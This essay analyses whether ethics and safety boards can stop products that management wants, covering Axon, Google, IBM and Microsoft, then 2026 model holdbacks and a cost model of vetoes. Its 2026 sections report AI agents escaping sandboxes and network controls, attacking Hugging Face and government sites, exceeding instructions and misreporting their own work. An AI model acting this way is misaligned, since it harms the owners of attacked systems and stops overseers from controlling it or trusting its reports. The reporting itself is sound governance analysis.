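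Nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned on June 6, and Axon paused the project. News reports differ on how many resigned, but the resignation statement has nine signatures. The board had eleven members in 2019.

Management's wishes were clear in this case, unlike with face recognition, because Smith publicly backed the drone after the ethics board had voted against even a small trial. But the drone was not close to sale, since Axon did not expect a working proof of concept until the following year. The vote itself stopped nothing, and the members had always known that Axon could reject their advice, as it had done before. Axon had also promised to consult them before making this kind of announcement, and by their account it broke the promise.

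Axon backed down only after nine respected board members resigned publicly, and no government seems to have forced it to. Resignation is an unusual veto because the members could use it only once, and it left Axon without a board to object the next time.

### What Axon has done since

In January 2023, Smith was still trying to persuade teachers and policymakers to accept armed drones, and Axon was promoting them at its own conference, according to Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Axon had also bought a military drone maker.

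In November 2026 Axon announced a further $1.2 billion investment in the drone company Skydio. The deal makes Axon the only seller of Skydio's drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to Police1's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*. Axon estimates that police and other emergency services in the two countries could spend about $13 billion on drones that reach an incident before officers do. Axon didn't mention arming the drones, and it does not appear to have put a Taser drone on sale. The resignations may have had a lasting effect on the Taser drone, but they didn't keep Axon out of the police drone business.

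Axon returned to face recognition after six years, when about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing cameras in December 2025 that could compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. The officers didn't see the matches, which staff reviewed later. Smith called this "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch, according to Ada Derana's *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025), a reprint of an Associated Press report. Axon (2025) said it was starting where the use of face recognition was already expanding, and would apply what it learned to future tests, including in the United States.

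Barry Friedman, a law professor and former chair of the ethics board, complained that Axon was going ahead with face recognition on body cameras without enough public debate or published evidence. Axon says the technology has become much more accurate, but concedes that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. In 2019 the board wanted face recognition to work equally well across races before anyone used it on body cameras, so by Axon's own account that condition still seems unmet.

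A fault stopped the trial's facial matching for a week, and Alberta's privacy regulator warned that it hadn't approved the test, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The police replied that they had to submit a privacy assessment but didn't need permission. As of April 2026, they still had to report on the trial before taking any further action.

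The practical obstacles are shrinking. Axon advertises its newest camera, the Body 5, as having 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and 20% longer battery life. If the 2019 decision rested largely on what cameras could do at the time, the case for it will weaken as cameras improve.

Axon replaced the old board in 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics. The council looks at a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. In November 2026, Axon's *Connected for Safety* still described the council's contribution as "ongoing input and feedback". Axon says it drew on the council's insights for the Edmonton trial, but there is no sign that the council could have stopped the trial.

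### Refusals inside Google, IBM and Microsoft

Google, IBM and Microsoft assigned their own employees to decide which projects to turn down. In 2021, their AI ethics chiefs told Reuters about several projects they had refused or restricted. Claims Journal also ran the Reuters investigation, as *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021).

In September 2020, a financial firm wanted Google's cloud business to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. The cloud business thought AI credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year. But a Google committee of about 20 managers, engineers and social scientists voted unanimously against the project, because software trained on past lending decisions can repeat past discrimination. The committee had already refused three similar proposals, and it now ruled out all such deals until somebody solved this problem.

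The "billions" describe a market Google hoped to enter, not the deal it refused, whose value isn't public. Still, the committee turned down more than one customer.

A company-wide panel of senior executives and engineers at Google blocked new features that claimed to detect emotions, because facial expressions don't mean the same thing in every culture. Early in the pandemic, an IBM board of about 20 department leaders refused a client who wanted face recognition adapted to spot fevers and face masks. The board members thought people could do the checks by hand with less intrusion on privacy.

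Microsoft had working software that could imitate a person's voice from a short recording. The company's reviewers debated it for more than two years and consulted Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, before allowing a full release in February 2021. They attached conditions, including proof that the person being imitated had consented.

In April 2018, Eric Horvitz, who then ran Microsoft's research labs, told a conference at Carnegie Mellon University that "significant sales have been cut off" because of the work of the AETHER committee, which he had helped to set up. In other cases, he said, Microsoft wrote limits into the contract, such as a ban on using the technology for face recognition. He didn't name the customers or the amounts, so it is unclear how large the lost sales were for a company that was taking in about $110 billion a year. AETHER only advised, so Microsoft's leaders had to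 agree to lose each sale.

The panels in these cases were often made up of executives or other senior staff, so a refusal may just be management changing its mind. The committees can still be useful, because people within a large company disagree, and a committee backed by management can stop a deal that a sales team badly wants. However, it might not be able to overrule a chief executive.

Many of these committees and review processes still exist. Microsoft continues to review higher-risk uses of its AI, and IBM still had its AI Ethics Board in 2025. Google has reorganised its reviews several times, and by 2025 an internal Responsibility and Safety Council was reviewing the work of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. None of these bodies is known to have the power to block a release that the chief executive insists on.

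### The outside boards Google promised

Google has also tried to involve outsiders, with much less success. When Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board as part of the deal. Google agreed but never published the members' names. According to The Economist's sister magazine 1843, the agreement gave the board control of DeepMind's core technology if the company ever built artificial general intelligence. This would have given the board more formal power than OpenAI's committee has now.

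DeepMind's original ethics board reportedly met once, in 2015, and then lapsed, apparently without making a decision. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

The outside council that Google announced in March 2019 was meant only to advise on problems such as face recognition and bias, and to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council before its first meeting, so it never reviewed a product. Management seems to have found it easier to abolish the council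 than to defend its choice of members.

### How the refusals do on the test

The table leaves out Google's two outside boards, which had no known decisions to test.

| Case | Ready, and expected to earn money? | Did management want it? | Did the board stop or change it? | Free of government pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon, face recognition | No | Unclear | It advised, and Smith decided | Doubtful |
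| Axon, Taser drone | No | Yes | The vote failed, but resignations led to a pause | Apparently |
| Google, lending | A client was interested, but there was no finished product | The cloud unit wanted the business; top management's view is unknown | Yes, though managers sat on the committee | Apparently |
| Google, emotion detection | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, though executives sat on the panel | Apparently |
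| IBM, face recognition | A client was interested, but there was no finished product | Unclear | Yes, though department leaders sat on the board | Apparently |
| Microsoft, voice imitation | Yes | Probably | Yes, with a delay and restrictions, after consulting the president | Apparently |
| Microsoft, lost sales | Money was at stake; the rest is unknown | Unknown | It advised, and leaders decided | Unknown |

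None of these cases clearly meets all four conditions. Microsoft's voice software probably comes closest. It existed, customers would pay for it, and reviewers held it up for longer than most AI models now stay on the market. The main doubt is whether anyone senior was impatient to release it. If Brad Smith was happy to wait, the reviewers were helping management decide.

### Whether committees only win small fights

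In most of these successes, the committees were only allowed to refuse single customers or minor features. IBM turned away one client, Google dropped some features from a much larger set of cloud services, and Axon kept selling cameras without face recognition. The lending decision is a partial exception because it closed off a whole line of business. But Google's cloud unit took in about $13 billion in 2020 without that business, so it gave up hoped-for growth rather than existing revenue.

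Axon's first report supports the suspicion more directly. The members wrote that they had received only a short briefing on the Taser 7, the Axon Body 3 camera and the Fleet 2 camera system for police cars, and hadn't deliberated about any of them. These were among the company's main products. The board chose to concentrate on new AI technology because it lacked the time and expertise to review everything.

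Public anger may also have made the refused business too damaging to pursue. This explanation fits Axon, where civil rights groups were objecting to face recognition before the board first met, and where the drone caused an uproar. It is less convincing for Google's lending project, because the public didn't know about the deal until Reuters reported the refusal a year later. The committee may have feared a future scandal, and according to the Reuters report, republished by NDTV, all three companies set up their committees as public scrutiny of AI failures was growing. But that is fairly weak pressure, and a committee that responds to it is doing roughly what it should.

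The successes also tended to be temporary. Axon tested face recognition after six years, Microsoft released its voice software after two, and Google refused credit scoring only until someone dealt with the bias. A reversal isn't necessarily a failure, because a committee that objects to an unreliable product should change its mind if the product becomes reliable. But somebody has to check whether it has, and the people who had set Axon's conditions were gone by the time the company decided that face recognition was ready to test.

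### Refusing a contract and refusing a flagship model

When Google's committee refused the lending project, the decision disappointed the financial firm and some sales staff but did not affect the rest of Google. The company had not spent years and large sums building something that only this client could use. A flagship model, by contrast, has already cost a great deal of money by the time a board sees it, and the developer needs it for most of its customers.

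A contract also specifies a customer and a purpose, so a committee can reject that purpose without blocking other business. Google could refuse to help with loans and still help banks detect fraud with similar tools. A flagship model, by contrast, can help one person attack a computer network and another fix a spreadsheet, and a board that stops its release withholds it from both. Management can then point to a long list of harmless uses that the board is delaying, which Google's sales staff couldn't do for credit scoring.

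Microsoft's handling of its voice software suggests a way around this. Reviewers could require consent and control who bought the software, instead of either banning it or letting anyone use it. A board reviewing a flagship model could ask for similar limits, such as blocking help with cyberattacks or selling the riskiest abilities only to approved customers. Management would find these limits much easier to accept than a halt, so its acceptance would be little evidence of what would happen if the board decided that no set of limits was good enough.

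## Models held back in 2026 and who made the decision

In April 2026 Anthropic sold its best model only to customers it had vetted, roughly as Microsoft had done with its voice software. In September OpenAI restricted a flagship model and dropped plans to release another. These were major products, unlike most of what the ethics committees turned down, so if safety boards were overruling managers anywhere, there should be evidence of it in these cases.

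### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model would not be available to the general public. It could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic explained in the system card, a safety report on the model, that this skill is useful both to people who repair software and to people who attack it. The company gave the model to a few partners so that people repairing software could start first.

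According to Claude Fast's unofficial guide, *Claude Mythos Preview*, the partners were 12 founding organisations and about 40 vetted operators of critical infrastructure. They paid $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model, five times the price of the less capable Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations. It gave up sales to everyone else but still earned money from the model. It is unclear how much more a general release would have brought in.

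At first Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted. Two months later it launched Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas, and kept the more permissive Mythos 5 for vetted customers. Restricted access, which began as an emergency measure, was by November a normal way to sell the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, and only vetted organisations can buy the Mythos version. By then the price had fallen to $8 per million tokens.

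Anthropic's managers seem to have made the original decision. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement about how a new model changes the company's risk assessment. But Anthropic added in a footnote that the policy hadn't required it to restrict Mythos Preview. Its formal assessment was that catastrophic risks remained low, and it thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if anyone could use the model.

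A board that only checked whether management had followed the policy would therefore have had no reason to object to a general release. Management deserves credit for being more careful than its own rules required, but this also means that nobody had to overrule it.

In February, Anthropic also spent 24 hours reviewing the behaviour of an early version of the model before letting employees use it widely, the first time it had done such a review. A day isn't long, but checking at this stage was sensible because a badly behaved model can damage a company's own systems before release.

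Anthropic's account of the release decision does not mention its directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though the trustees might still have had a say. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Without those terms, it is impossible to tell whether the trustees can block a decision about selling the most capable model in the company's history.

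The trust may also have less control over the board than four of seven seats would normally give it. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trustees elect three directors outright. They nominate a fourth, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. In a dispute with the founders over a release, the trustees might be able to rely on only three votes.

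*Behold Mythos!* reports that some observers suspect Anthropic stresses the dangers of its models to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology. They may be partly right, but Anthropic could have published the same frightening test results and still sold the model to everyone, as OpenAI more or less did five months later.

### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its new model Astra and was pausing some work on it, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*. Staff had to stop any internal project involving Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI To Slow Down Astra Model Release Over ‘Critical’ Cyber Capabilities* lists some of these rules, including limits on the model's network connections, tests in isolated environments, and monitors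 that read its reasoning and can step in. OpenAI also planned to have government bodies and independent safety institutes test the model before giving outsiders wider access.

OpenAI said from the start that it would release Astra eventually. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That seems a little generous to OpenAI, since Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview over the same concerns in April.

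By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the Critical level, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. During a test, the model also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

A limited set of organisations got Astra first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful hacking abilities. The release came 27 days after the August announcement. The true delay could be longer or shorter, because there is no missed public launch date to measure it from.

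OpenAI released Astra after becoming more certain that the model was dangerous. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Critical rating calls for stronger safeguards but doesn't forbid a release, and OpenAI argued that its safeguards were now good enough. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was relying on other protections, such as software that watches for misuse, to catch the roughly one in twelve attempts that Astra didn't refuse.

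OpenAI also ran a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, in which the model could go after forbidden targets instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

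Both results could be right because the tests were different. An independent board should still hear about such a disagreement before a release, and there is no sign that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee did.

OpenAI doesn't mention the committee, the Safety Advisory Group or the joint board with Microsoft in its account of the path to release. It wrote only that "we" delayed the work and "we" believe the safeguards are sufficient. The committee's members presumably knew about Astra, because OpenAI had promised to brief them on major releases, and they may even have asked for the delay. But OpenAI's framework already required stronger protections for a model this capable, so OpenAI would have needed a few weeks to build them whether or not the committee existed.

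The delay cost OpenAI a few weeks of sales of its best model, though it hasn't put a figure on the loss. The safeguards also put future sales at risk. OpenAI warned customers that its monitors might pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, and a customer whose task stops halfway can easily try a competitor. OpenAI's managers decided for themselves to accept this risk, and they were able to launch the product.

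### GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse

OpenAI gave up more by holding back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model within days or weeks, aiming for October, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI meant to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

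But the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two kinds of safety test. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its instructions by continuing tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy. OpenAI had made the model more persistent, which made it more likely to push past restrictions to finish a task.

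On September 28 OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release the model. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called this a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had "chosen not to release" it. "Cancellation" is probably the better word, since Reporter.gr writes that OpenAI would focus instead on making future, more capable models safer. In late November Anthropic was still comparing its newest model with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests but doesn't prove that OpenAI hadn't released 6.1 by then.

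NPR and Reporter.gr credit the company and its researchers with the decision, and neither mentions the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee did demand the cancellation, that would be its most important action so far, and OpenAI would have had good reason to say so.

Management may also have had commercial reasons to hold the model back. An assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, because a programmer who asks it to fix a bug wants to know whether the bug is fixed.

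The cancellation hurt OpenAI in some ways. OpenAI announced it one day before its annual conference for software developers, where it has often shown off new products, and it competes hard with Anthropic for those customers. But OpenAI skipped only one upgrade, which is a much smaller loss than skipping a generation. Its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had been on sale for less than a month. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said that more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

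Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had also delayed a model, one in its Muse series, over safety and security concerns. He said this while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful enough already. It is unclear who first asked for the delay. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace directors who disagree with him, so probably no board there could stop a release he was determined to make.

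### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused the training of models in 2026. This differs from holding back a product because the company does not yet have a finished model to release, though journalists often treat the two as the same kind of decision.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It used the time to isolate its training systems better and monitor them more closely. Some larger reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) runs for future versions of Astra had to wait until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

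In a later incident, on September 20, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models, and promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The model in this incident wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra, although the two stories broke within days of each other.

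The delay to Anthropic's pretraining that Dario Amodei announced in November belongs here too.

These pauses may have done more for safety than any decision about a release, since both of OpenAI's incidents happened before there was a product to launch. They could also cost a company revenue, because a model that starts training late will probably go on sale late, though the company can make up lost time by training faster or testing less. A board that could stop training would have a useful power. OpenAI's committee was overseeing the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, so it might have influenced when training restarted, but OpenAI again wrote only that "we" paused and "we" resumed.

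### Two models the government restricted

The US government, not a safety board, made the decision in the clearest 2026 case of a release being stopped against a company's wishes. On June 12, days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a government order under export control powers that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

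Anthropic switched off both models for every customer because it concluded that this was the only way to be sure of complying with the US order. The government hadn't ordered a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

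In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. It believed officials had learned of a way to bypass something, presumably the models' safeguards. Anthropic apologised to customers and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. The government later let it restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and by November Anthropic was selling newer versions of both models.

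This case easily meets the first two conditions of the test for an override, because the models were on sale and earning money, and management plainly wanted to keep selling them. It fails the other two because the government stopped the sales. It also shows that a developer can withdraw its flagship at very short notice when somebody with enough power insists. Anthropic did so after the product had reached customers, although companies sometimes talk as if a late halt were practically impossible.

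This case is a weak argument for government vetoes, though. According to Anthropic, the government sent a letter that didn't explain what was wrong with the model. A good safety board would explain the problem so that the company could fix it.

The other case is GPT-5.6, also from June, which OpenAI reportedly restricted at the Trump administration's request, with officials approving customers one by one. If the second-hand reports are right, the result for the public was much the same as with Mythos Preview, a powerful model that only selected organisations could use. Anthropic chose its own customers in April, whereas OpenAI apparently needed permission for each one.

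### Which pressures came first

Most of the uproar over AI safety in the second half of 2026 came after the first of these decisions, so it probably does not explain all of them.

Of all the decisions to hold back a model in 2026, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April has the best claim to be voluntary. It came before Anthropic confidentially filed on June 1 to list its shares (a date given in *The Filing*, thesythesis.ai), before the government's order in June, and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. None of these events can explain the restriction, although Anthropic was probably already considering a listing by April. Government organisations had tested the model and knew what it could do, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they demanded the restriction.

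It is harder to say this about anything after June 12. The government had shut down a competitor's flagship model with a single letter, so OpenAI had to consider that its own might be next, even if no official threatened it. The White House official who described OpenAI's disclosures about Astra as voluntary may have been telling the truth, but a company has an obvious reason to volunteer information to a government that can take its product off the market.

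OpenAI's decisions about Astra in August also came after the Hugging Face attack. The attack gave OpenAI good reasons of its own to be careful and wasn't itself external pressure. OpenAI openly linked its two-week training pause to the attack. The attack also brought investigators, but Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry in September, about a week after Astra's release, so it can't explain the delay in August.

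The role of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is less clear. An official confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating the leading AI companies, but the investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so OpenAI may have known about it when it slowed Astra. The investigation is very unlikely to explain what Anthropic did in April.

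The pressure was greatest around GPT-6.1 Astra. By September 28, OpenAI was facing Hawley's inquiry, had just paused training, and had admitted that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due at the White House the next day, where they signed a voluntary safety accord. OpenAI's spokesperson also promised to work with Florida and other states on AI policy, which suggests that the company was also thinking about state governments.

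None of this shows that OpenAI cancelled the model to please politicians. The test results Jain described would be a good reason to hold back a model at any time. OpenAI announced the decision without disclosing when it made it, so it could have decided before some of these pressures arose. Still, a company about to meet the president would have a political incentive to cancel a risky model rather than release it.

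Anthropic's stock market listing came too late to affect most of these decisions. The company filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, after every release decision described here, and sold shares in November. Of Anthropic's own decisions, only the pretraining delay came at around the same time, and investors would normally want a company to speed up rather than delay.

### How the cases score

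The table uses the same four conditions as before. It leaves out the pauses in training, which all fail the first condition. "No known role" means the companies' statements and the press reports cited above don't credit a safety board. A board might still have acted in private, as OpenAI's committee has done before.

On the present evidence, no case meets all four conditions. The assessment of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely to change if more information comes out. The model was nearly ready, and OpenAI had planned to sell it. If minutes or testimony later showed that executives still wanted to launch it and the committee refused, the case would meet the first three conditions, and the only remaining dispute would be how much the politicians were involved.

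| Case | Ready, and expected to earn money? | Did management want it? | Did a board stop or change it? | Free of government pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, limited release (April) | Yes | No, management chose the limits | No known role | Apparently |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suspension (June) | Yes, already on sale | Yes | No, the government did | No |
| GPT-5.6, restricted release (June) | Apparently | Presumably | No, the government reportedly did | No |
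| GPT-6 Astra, delay and restricted release (August–September) | Nearly | It wanted a release, but chose the delay and the limits | No known role | Doubtful |
| Muse, delay (by September) | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled release (September) | Nearly | It planned the release, then apparently changed its mind | No known role | Doubtful |

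## Why commercial pressure defeats some vetoes and not others

Google's ethics committee had almost no legal protection, yet it turned down a lending project. Nobody has documented a safety board stopping a flagship model that management wanted to sell, even though OpenAI's committee has far more formal power than Google's did. Formal power therefore can't explain the difference. A better explanation starts by comparing what a delay would cost the company with what an accident would cost it and the consequences managers would face for ignoring the board.

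### The cost of waiting and the cost of defiance

Suppose a developer has finished a model and its safety board wants more time to remove a danger. Five quantities matter:

- D is the revenue the company loses through a delay long enough to remove the danger.
- p is the chance of serious harm if the company releases the model now.
- L is the company's own share of that harm, such as lawsuits and lost customers.
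- S is the harm to everyone, including the company.
- K is what managers pay for defying the board, for example when staff resign, somebody sues or customers stop trusting the company.

To keep things simple, treat D as the whole cost of delay. If managers release the model now, the company loses pL on average, which is the chance of harm multiplied by its share of the harm. If they wait, it loses D. Managers who care only about the company's money will therefore release whenever D is larger than pL. A board that cares about everyone compares D with pS instead, and wants a delay whenever D is smaller. The two sides disagree only when:

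pL < D < pS

If D is below this range, managers would wait without being told to. If D is above it, even the board should think the delay isn't worth it. Inside the range, managers who defy the board expect to lose pL + K, while managers who obey lose D. So they obey only if K is greater than D − pL.

In an example with invented numbers, a model would bring in $10 billion a year, so a month's delay would cost about $0.83 billion. The chance of serious harm is 1%, and that harm would cost the company $20 billion and everyone $200 billion. Releasing now therefore has an expected cost of $0.2 billion to the company and $2 billion to everyone, so management prefers to release and the board prefers to wait. The veto holds only if defying the board would cost managers more than about $0.63 billion.

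The table keeps the other invented numbers and changes how long it takes to remove the danger.

| Delay needed | D | Management prefers | Board prefers | K needed for the veto to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $0.19 billion | Delay | Delay | None |
| One month | $0.83 billion | Release | Delay | More than $0.63 billion |
| Two months | $1.67 billion | Release | Delay | More than $1.47 billion |
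| Three months | $2.5 billion | Release | Release | No veto to enforce |

A board's legal powers affect this calculation only through K, which can be very small. Microsoft probably gained little by testing GPT-4 in India before the joint board had reviewed it, but nobody punished the company, so a small gain was enough to make the test worthwhile. Axon had little to lose by pausing its Taser drone, which was still far from sale, and nine resignations made continuing more damaging to the company. In the example, the veto would hold only if the company faced more than 600 of the $1 million fines that California's SB 53 allows.

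Employees can raise or lower K. They raise it by threatening to leave if managers ignore a safety board, but at OpenAI in November 2023 they threatened to leave unless the chief executive came back. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, warns that Anthropic's founders and employees could likewise side against the trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust in a dispute over delaying a model. Dissolving the trust would require approval from all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, so any one founder could prevent it.

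### What the calculation leaves out

Customers also lose when a release is delayed, since a better model might help a doctor reach a diagnosis or a programmer fix a security flaw. Suppose users in the example would gain $1.5 billion from having the model a month earlier. The delay would then cost about $2.3 billion in total, more than the $2 billion of expected harm. A board that counted users' gains should therefore allow the release.

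Sam Altman seems to give the benefits of AI a lot of weight. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, which is true, but the members of OpenAI's safety committee are also unelected.

Other omissions strengthen the board's case. Some of the revenue a company loses during a delay goes to its competitors, and the public mostly doesn't share that loss. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so in a terrible disaster S would keep growing long after L had stopped. Managers and the board therefore have the most to disagree about when the possible harm is greatest.

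The example also assumes that everyone agrees on p, the chance of harm. With the other numbers unchanged, managers would choose the one-month delay on their own if they thought p was above about 4.2%, and the board should drop its objection if it thought p was below about 0.42%. Everything in between is open to dispute, because nobody can measure the chance of a disaster that precisely.

Anthropic (2026) describes this problem in explaining its new safety policy. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

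Managers who want to launch can therefore respond to an objection by arguing that p is smaller than the board thinks. If the members give way, the managers have not defied the board, so they do not incur K.

### How competitors make a veto harder to keep

A competitor makes waiting more expensive, because customers who switch during a delay may not come back. If a month's delay eventually cost the company two months of revenue, D in the example would double and the veto would need a K of more than $1.47 billion. Waiting may also prevent very little harm if criminals can already buy an equally dangerous model from a competitor.

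In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI explained that under its updated rules, "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The only reason it gave was the need to respond to "shifts in the frontier landscape", presumably because strict safeguards on one model achieve less when a similar model is available without them.

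OpenAI said it would make an adjustment only after confirming that the risks had really changed and judging that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism straight away.

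The conditions are better than nothing, and the promise to tell the public is a good one, but the condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks. If a competitor's model already gives hackers most of what they want, OpenAI can truthfully argue that its own model adds little risk. The competitor can then point to OpenAI's weaker safeguards and make the same argument. The whole industry could become less careful through steps that each look harmless.

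OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could still halt a release that the adjusted rules allowed, but it would have to do so just after a competitor had launched, when OpenAI would lose the most from a delay. The clause that allows the adjustment may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

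### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic went further and gave up a promise that had not depended on what competitors did. In its original 2023 policy, quoted by PC Gamer, it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the commitment covered deployment as well as development.

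Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, now lists the safeguards the company thinks the whole industry should adopt, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic attributes this to a "collective action problem". If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

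Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. As an example, Anthropic cited the highest of RAND's security standards, which the research organisation itself considers "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

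The collective action argument is serious, but Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It dropped its promise to pause because keeping it might become too expensive later. Such a promise is useful only if it lasts until pausing is expensive, so this is discouraging evidence about voluntary promises in general.

Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead and strong evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risks under control, and it needs time to do the same. Both promises apply when a delay would do Anthropic relatively little commercial harm, either because customers have no better model to switch to or because its competitors are being equally careful.

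Anthropic's promise about having a lead covers models that can dramatically speed up AI research. In November Anthropic told American regulators that they should treat this threshold as already reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article based on Gizmodo's reporting. But the promise probably has little effect at the moment, because with OpenAI selling GPT-6 Astra, it would be hard for Anthropic to claim that nobody was close behind.

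In April 2026 Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, and the July version keeps this wording. The addition is welcome, but it does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

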